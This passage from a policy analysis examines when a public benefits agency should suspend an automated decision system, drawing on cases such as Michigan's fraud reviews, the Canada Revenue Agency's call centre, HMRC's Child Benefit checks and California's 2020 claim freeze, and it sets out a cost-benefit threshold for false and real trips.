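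Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency left new fraud decisions to trained staff after August 2015, but it took two years to finish rechecking the old ones. In the first four months of 2017, staff reviewed about 830 cases a week. They often needed facts that had never been in the computer system. The agency reports that 15% of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and obtained new information. Employers' weekly wage figures were often hard to get.

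Australia will have taken about two and a half years to resume cancelling benefits for persistent failures, because it first has to hire officers to decide the cases. The fallback was to hold cancellations, so people kept their payments in the meantime, but such a wait would have been intolerable in a system that approved payments.

Even an agency that can call on experienced people needs time to add capacity. The Canada Revenue Agency answered 37% of calls in late June and early July 2025 and 70% in mid-September. In *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), its briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, the agency credits extra staff. It had kept 850 agents whose contracts were about to end and was rehiring about 400 others. The improvement took 11 weeks, and part of it may have come from a seasonal fall in calls. If an agency starts looking for staff on the day of a trip,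 it probably won't have them until after the suspension ends.

### Whether staff are more accurate than the system

Canada's auditors tested the accuracy of the same tax agency's staff. Between February and May 2025, they made 167 calls and asked general questions about tax and benefits. They also checked 153 recordings of real calls, some of which concerned the caller's own account.

| Subject | Auditors' general questions: accurate | General questions in recordings: accurate | Account questions in recordings: accurate |
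|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business tax | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The middle column covers only a few calls in each subject, because about four in five calls concern an account. The agency accepted the findings but pointed out that accuracy was 94% in its own reviews. Most of the calls it reviewed were about accounts, so the two results are compatible. Staff usually get the answer right when they can look it up on a screen, but many make mistakes when they have to explain a rule.

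The way the agency managed its staff may explain part of this. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, while sticking to the schedule and handling calls quickly counted for 45%. Agents received less than 30 minutes of coaching a year. The same agents might do considerably better with different priorities.

The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, and it answered two correctly. Other public AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are too few for a firm comparison, since two correct answers out of six are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78%. The test was also harder for Charlie than for the other tools. According to the auditor general's testimony on openparliament.ca, Charlie had only general information on personal income tax, but four of the six questions were about benefits or business tax.

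The agency has since introduced a chatbot based on generative AI, which was about 90% accurate in tests before its release, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). If its accuracy fell to 80% and a trip condition suspended it, callers with general questions would go to staff who, in the auditors' test, answered between 17% and 56% of such questions correctly. Before choosing a threshold for an assistant, an agency should test the assistant and the staff who would replace it on the same questions.

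In an experiment reported in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. A control group worked alone, and the others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
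|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, because the caseworkers alone got about half the questions wrong. Taking it away could have made their advice worse. But these caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes and could not look anything up, so specialists in a benefits agency would probably score higher.

A suspension, including one caused by a false trip, can also remove useful help when staff make the final decision themselves. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Social workers could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen group of families before deciding whether to investigate. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children in those families, although the social workers investigated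 no more families overall. They did not simply follow the score, which seems to have drawn their attention to other relevant facts.

The threshold for a trip should therefore depend on the fallback. The invented service's original rule suspends the model when 9% of sampled decisions are wrong. If caseworkers deciding from scratch got 12% wrong, handing them the work at that point would lead to more mistakes. A hold avoids this problem because nobody makes new adverse decisions in place of the model.

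### Reviewers who follow a faulty system

Having staff review each output takes far fewer people than having them decide each case from scratch, but it works only if the reviewers notice when the system is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Its strength appears to depend on the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

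Some evidence suggests that staff often fail to correct an AI system's mistakes. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 85% of a chatbot's correct answers but also 59% of its incorrect ones, even in clear-cut cases. Gosciak and colleagues found that wrong suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds on the questions the control group found easiest. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had taken over from the computer.

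Other studies find the opposite mistake more often. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to an AI tool's wrong answer in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often. Members of the public did this in 718 cases, compared with 143 in which they switched to a wrong answer. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem that the tool fails to mention, which is the mistake a reviewer makes when the invented model lets a bad claim through.

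Studies disagree about automation bias partly because they used different kinds of participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online volunteers with no stake in the task. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on work that resembled their own, and the studies that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence. Experienced caseworkers may therefore resist a faulty model better than the early experiments suggest, though Michigan's investigators were also doing their own jobs.

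Reviewers can do more damage by rejecting correct answers than by missing wrong ones. Suppose a fault makes 10% of the invented model's answers wrong. Reviewers like the invented service's auditors, who miss one error in five and reject one correct answer in fifty, would reduce the error rate to 3.8%. Reviewers like the health workers would raise it to almost 20%. They would catch some of the wrong answers but overturn 15% of the right ones, and there would be nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

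An agency can find out which kind of reviewers it has by mixing cases with known answers into their work. Fifty cases that the model got wrong and fifty that it got right would give a rough estimate of both rates. Reviewers should also record their own answer before they see the model's. This takes nearly as long as deciding from scratch, so it removes most of the labour saving, but without it the agency cannot tell whether the review is independent.

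### Whether people lose the skill

Staff who have worked with a system for years may no longer do the job well without it. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination. AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen during the procedure. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

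They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for differences between patients, such as age and sex.

The study was observational, so the loss may have another cause. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, that it is unclear why the later patients were examined without AI, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced growths per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

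A newer trial suggests the opposite. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI tool, while they used it and after they lost access to it.

| Share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With AI | After removal |
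|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the removal than before the tool arrived. This trial is closer to a suspension than the Polish study, because its doctors lost the tool, whereas the Polish centres were still using it for other patients. But the trial can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations after the removal.

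Neither study is much of a guide to office work, because the doctors went on examining patients themselves, with or without the tool, and the studies measured changes over months. When an agency fully automates a decision, its caseworkers may go years without making that decision themselves. Meanwhile, the law changes and people who knew the old procedure leave. These changes are likely to leave the agency without staff who can take over well before any individual forgets how to assess a claim.

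### What has to exist before the rule takes effect

The agency first needs a list of named people whose managers have agreed to release them, and it should reassess every year how much work they can handle. At Canada's tax agency, the number of agents fell from 7,782 in March 2023 to 4,547 two years later, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the share of calls answered within 15 minutes fell from 70% to 18%. Headcount alone can overstate capacity, because the average call had lengthened from about ten minutes in 2019–20 to 16. The 4,547 agents could handle only as many calls as about 2,800 agents could at the earlier length, and the tax agency had 3,517 agents in 2019–20.

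Those people also need working logins, access to the tax and employment records the model uses, and a way to enter a decision while the model is off. The last is easy to overlook. Australia's program, for instance, gave officers no way to reject an excuse without cancelling the payment.

Regular practice keeps staff knowledge current. HMRC dropped its employment check because temporary staff could not do it. A trial with a few of them before the launch would have shown this. If the invented service rotated its 200 weekly audits among the 60 people on its list, each would decide about three claims a week without adding staff hours. They would all need the same training first, or the measured error rate would vary with who was on duty.

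Finally, the agency should rehearse the handover. One day a year, the 60 caseworkers could decide 600 claims from scratch while the model kept running and the agency still used its answers. If a claim took them an hour instead of 45 minutes, they could decide 2,250 claims a week instead of 3,000, and a one-week suspension would leave a backlog of 7,750. A second team should measure the caseworkers' error rate by checking a sample of their decisions. Until a rehearsal shows that the staff can keep the backlog within the agency's limit and make fewer mistakes than a model at the threshold, the trip condition should trigger a hold or provisional payments. If neither is possible, it should only send an alert.

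## What a false trip costs

An agency that has arranged its fallback still has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a system stops. The right threshold depends on how much harm would come from stopping a working system and how much from leaving a faulty one running. If a system may be wrongly taking people's money, waiting for near-certainty would be waiting too long. A one-in-ten suspicion of a fault, however, would not be enough to justify stopping payments that people live on.

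### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the system is faulty, F the cost of a false trip, and H the harm the agency avoids by stopping a faulty system. Suspending is a mistake if the system is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Continuing is a mistake if the system is faulty, so its expected cost is pH. The agency should suspend when

pH > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + H)

If a false trip costs £100,000 and stopping a real fault saves £300,000, the agency should suspend once the probability of a fault passes 25%.

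H is a net figure because even a faulty system usually does some useful work, and the agency must subtract the value of that work from the harm that suspension prevents. Different people also bear the two losses.

| | System that makes adverse decisions | System that approves payments |
|---|---|---|
| F, the cost of a false trip | Taxpayers, because overpayments and fraud continue | Claimants, who wait for their money |
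| H, the harm avoided | People who would wrongly have lost money | Taxpayers if the fault overpays people, claimants if it refuses them |

Doctors face the same choice when they consider treating a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula with different names. It gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm), where the benefit is to patients who have the disease and the harm is to those who don't. It also adds a factor for how heavily the person deciding weighs the harm of treatment. Unlike a patient weighing risks to his or her own body, an official weighs a claimant's loss against the taxpayer's. A minister should therefore choose that factor and publish it, instead of leaving it to the manager whose savings target is at stake.

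To apply the rule, the agency needs an estimate of *p*. Suppose the invented service has a real fault once every two years. With its CUSUM threshold at 7, false trips happen about once every six years, so about three in four trips are real and *p* is 75%. At a threshold of 5, false trips happen about every ten months and *p* is only 29%. The lower threshold makes sense only if a false trip does less than about two-fifths of the harm that a real trip prevents.

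### Savings that a pause only postpones

HMRC's travel checks show how easily officials could overstate F. When HMRC paused the checks, it moved the enquiries it had yet to start to the second rollout. Savings for the first year fell well short of the £128 million HMRC had assumed, but it expects the five-year total, originally £366 million, to stay broadly unchanged. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout, or about £2,500 each. An official who used that average to conclude that holding back 1,000 enquiries costs £2.5 million would be counting savings that HMRC still expects to make as lost.

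The real loss is the benefit that ineligible families keep receiving during the pause. In 2026–27, Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child, or about £40 a week for an average family. If 61% of the enquiries would have found an ineligible claimant, as in the pilot, a four-week pause on 1,000 enquiries costs 610 × £40 × 4, or about £98,000. That is about 4% of £2.5 million, and HMRC may recover some of it as debt. The cost would be higher if HMRC lacked the staff to catch up, because later enquiries would also start late.

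If the employment check were missing, as it was in 2025, about 220 of the 1,000 enquiries would go to people whom the check would have cleared, and 380 to ineligible claimants. A four-week pause, about as long as HMRC took to bring the check back, would spare the 220 families but let the 380 ineligible claimants collect another £61,000. H is therefore 220 times the harm to each family, minus £61,000.

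| Value placed on the harm to each family | H | Suspend when the probability of a fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| £63 | Less than zero | Never |
| £500 | £49,000 | 66% |
| £1,000 | £159,000 | 38% |
| £2,000 | £379,000 | 20% |

The £63 is the average compensation HMRC had paid by April 2026 to the few claimants who received any. It is far too low a value for the harm of weeks without money, but an agency that never discusses that value may end up using a similar figure, or zero. If officials also treated the full £2,500 per enquiry as lost, suspension would make sense only if they valued the harm to each family at more than £11,000. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC spell out how much risk it will accept in such checks, and one way to do that would be to state a monetary value for the harm of a wrongly stopped payment.

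Lost savings are harder to recover when the money goes to criminals. The California State Auditor (2021) examined how the state's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, handled fraud during the pandemic. The auditor found that the department had accidentally removed a safeguard for four months and, in that time, paid $1 billion to claimants whose identities were in doubt. Some of those claimants may have been genuine, but the state has little hope of recovering money from someone who used a stolen name. A false trip on a system that blocks identity theft could therefore become expensive within days, whereas HMRC knows who its claimants are and can go back to them later.

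### What late payments do to households

If a system approves payments, a false trip may leave eligible people without money. When unemployment claims surged in the United States in spring 2020, understaffed state agencies with old computers paid some people on time and others weeks late. *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption* (Gelman, Orlando and Patki) compared 1,638 people whose benefits were late with 3,384 who received theirs promptly. The records came from payroll debit cards, so most of these people had low incomes. The two groups had looked alike before they lost their jobs, which suggests that the delays were largely due to chance.

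During the delays, which lasted about five weeks, people whose benefits were late had $408 a week less income than the others and spent $188 a week less. Their spending on food and groceries fell by 42% and their debt payments by 57%. Spending rose again after the back pay arrived, and over the full ten weeks it was about the same in both groups. Such a delay adds almost nothing to an agency's costs, because the agency pays the same total in the end, but a household that has gone short of food for weeks does not make up for it by spending more on food later.

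*Association Between Receipt of Unemployment Insurance and Food Insecurity* gives a more direct measure of hardship. Among people who had lost work, the share eating less for lack of money fell by 8.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 11.1) in the four weeks after they began to receive benefits. If a false trip held up 1,000 first payments, roughly 80 more households might cut back on food. The delay may also affect mental health. *Economic shocks, food insufficiency and mental health* reports that people who lost income during the pandemic were 13 percentage points more likely to have symptoms of anxiety. That study covers lost income in general, though, and people who expect to be paid eventually may worry less.

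Shops and landlords lose as well. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compares states whose benefit systems still ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, with states that had replaced it. Between March and December 2020, card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states, where long payment delays were more common. Navarrete estimates that this reduced national output by at least $40 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the COBOL states tended to vote Democratic and were more cautious about the virus, which would also have reduced spending. Navarrete adjusts for this using the 2016 vote. A single agency's false trip would be far too small to show up in national output, but it would reduce local spending in a similar way.

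As a rough calculation, suppose a system approves payments of $400 a week and a suspension holds them all for five weeks. The hold costs at least the $940 of spending that each eligible claimant's household gives up, and saves $2,000 for each ineligible claimant. Even if the agency is certain that the system is faulty, holding every payment is worthwhile only when more than 940 ÷ (940 + 2,000), or 32%, of the claims are ineligible. A fault that raised wrong approvals from 5% to 10% would be far below that threshold. The agency should keep paying provisionally while it repairs the fault, and stop payments only where it has evidence against the particular claim.

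### California's payment freeze

California froze people's benefits on a large scale at the end of 2020. It did not suspend an automated system, but a false trip that holds payments would affect claimants in the same way.

*Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser, reports that in December 2020 the Employment Development Department hired a consultant to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped paying them without warning until the claimants proved their identity. More than half, about 600,000, turned out to be legitimate, and those workers went several weeks without benefits.

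*Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021), an earlier report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, put the number of frozen claims at 1.4 million. The department gave the California State Auditor a similar count, saying it had contacted more than 1.2 million claimants to check their identity and over 150,000 to check other conditions. It began sending notices only on 6 January. ABC10, a Sacramento television station, reported that hundreds of thousands of people had been without benefits for at least a month, and that the rush to verify identities was causing further delays.

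The department had good reason to worry about fraud. State officials later estimated pandemic losses at about $20 billion, nearly all of it in temporary federal programmes. Rita Saenz, then the department's director, told lawmakers that its new measures had stopped an estimated $120 billion in attempted fraud, according to CBS News. A later director, Nancy Farias, told CalMatters (2023) that the department had set its fraud filters aggressively on other states' advice. Farias called it a mistake to stop such measures, according to the Associated Press' *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny*. But the State Auditor found that the department did not measure how well any of its tools detected fraud, so it could not tell which were delaying legitimate claims needlessly.

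The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the department should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their payments. Whether that would have been better depends on how much harm a late payment does. Suppose the freeze and the notice period would each have lasted four weeks, all the payments were the same size, and all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent. The freeze then delayed payments to 600,000 genuine workers and blocked payments on 500,000 fraudulent claims. Giving notice would have been better if delaying a dollar to a genuine worker did more than 83 cents' worth of harm. If the harm is only the 46 cents by which spending fell in Gelman and colleagues' study, the freeze was the better choice.

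But some of the unconfirmed claims were probably genuine. The office points out that people may not reply because their benefits have already run out or because they have given up trying to send documents. At one point earlier in the pandemic, fewer than 1% of callers reached anyone at the department. If 200,000 of the 500,000 claims were genuine, the break-even point falls to 38 cents, and giving notice would have been better. The department had no estimate of how many were genuine when it froze the claims.

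It could also have matched its response to the strength of the evidence against each claim. In one case, more than 1,700 claims came from a single address. Freezing those at once and giving 30 days' notice where the evidence was weaker would have stopped some of the most obvious fraud while cutting off fewer genuine workers.

The department was poorly prepared for other freezes too. During the pandemic, it had Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit accounts. The State Auditor found that it had no plan to help the legitimate claimants affected. In December 2021, it froze 345,000 disability claims. Calls surged and many went unanswered, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site. An agency that cannot answer the calls a freeze will produce should assume a higher F.

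### False trips and alarm fatigue

People who see many false alarms start to ignore alarms or switch them off, a pattern called alarm fatigue, which Ye noted in chemical plant operators. Staff may also switch off alerts that could be correct, as happened with Michigan's sepsis model.

A false trip therefore has a further cost later, when officials override a real one. If each false trip raises the probability of such an override by *r*, the agency should add *r* × H to F. In the HMRC example with a harm of £1,000 per family, an *r* of 10% raises the required probability from 38% to 42%. The effect could be much larger at a sensitive threshold. With the invented service's CUSUM set at 5, about five trips in seven would be false, and officials might reasonably come to expect every trip to be false. The agency can estimate *r* by recording each override and later checking whether the system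 had been faulty.

### Trust and unlawful decisions

Lost public trust has no obvious price. HMRC acknowledges that its first rollout damaged trust, and in March 2026 the Public Accounts Committee said that the government was not doing enough to assure people that it uses data analytics against fraud appropriately. A family that no longer believes HMRC's letters may not answer the next one. A false trip can also damage trust if claimants hear that a system has stopped but never learn that it was working properly. An agency can limit this damage by publishing the result of its check.

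A stronger objection to the whole calculation is that a public body has no authority to take someone's money without a legal basis, however much it saves. On this view, an agency should stop raising unlawful debts rather than weigh them against savings. The Robodebt scheme supports this argument even on financial grounds, because it ended up costing more than it saved.

The usual reply is that officials seldom know for certain that a decision is unlawful. In September 2023, Australia's employment department knew only that its benefit cancellations might be unlawful. Stopping a system can also break the law, because an agency that halts a system that approves payments may withhold money people are legally entitled to.

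Both points are sound, but they don't answer most of the objection. Once an agency has firm advice that a kind of adverse decision is unlawful, it should stop making such decisions, and no calculation is needed. Until then it can use the rule, with *p* as the probability that the decisions are unlawful. In the Australian case, stopping would have cost the government about A$1,500 per cancellation if the cancellations were lawful, and continuing cost each person the same amount if they were unlawful. Counting only the money, the department should have stopped once it thought the cancellations were more likely than not to be unlawful. If A$1,500 matters twice as much to a person with no other income as it does to the government, the department should have stopped once the probability reached 33%.

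When a system approves payments, the agency should stop only the unlawful step, such as an automatic refusal, and keep paying everyone else.

### Smaller and shorter stops

An agency can also reduce F by suspending the model for only some claims. Suppose the invented service's model does badly on an unfamiliar group that makes up 10% of claims, and that a full suspension would do as much harm as it prevented. The agency should then suspend the whole model only if the probability of a fault is above 50%. If it suspends the model for that group alone, F falls by about nine-tenths while H hardly changes, because nearly all the extra errors are in the group. The required probability drops to about 9%.

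HMRC used this approach in its second rollout, leaving out everyone in Northern Ireland until April 2026. It then brought back those who had not travelled to Ireland, because they were about as likely to be ineligible as claimants elsewhere.

A short pause does less harm than a long one, especially where a long one would exhaust households' savings or build up a backlog. In autumn 2020, California stopped taking new unemployment claims for two weeks so that staff could work through old ones and the department could introduce new identity software. The backlog fell from a peak of 1.8 million claims to about 500,000 by mid-November, probably only partly because of the pause, but by 13 January it was above 800,000 again. At least half of those claims were on hold until claimants sent more information, and pausing new claims could do little to speed that up.

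The best use of a short pause is to find out whether there is a fault. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. In the HMRC example, a one-week pause on 1,000 enquiries costs about £24,000. If checking 200 cases during that week would reliably show whether the employment check was missing, HMRC would extend the pause only when there was a fault. If harm is valued at £1,000 per family, a one-week pause is then worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 13%, compared with 38% for a four-week suspension.

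If the invented service had similar costs, the 29% probability of a fault at a CUSUM total of 5 would justify a one-week hold, but a full suspension would be justified only once the total reached 7.
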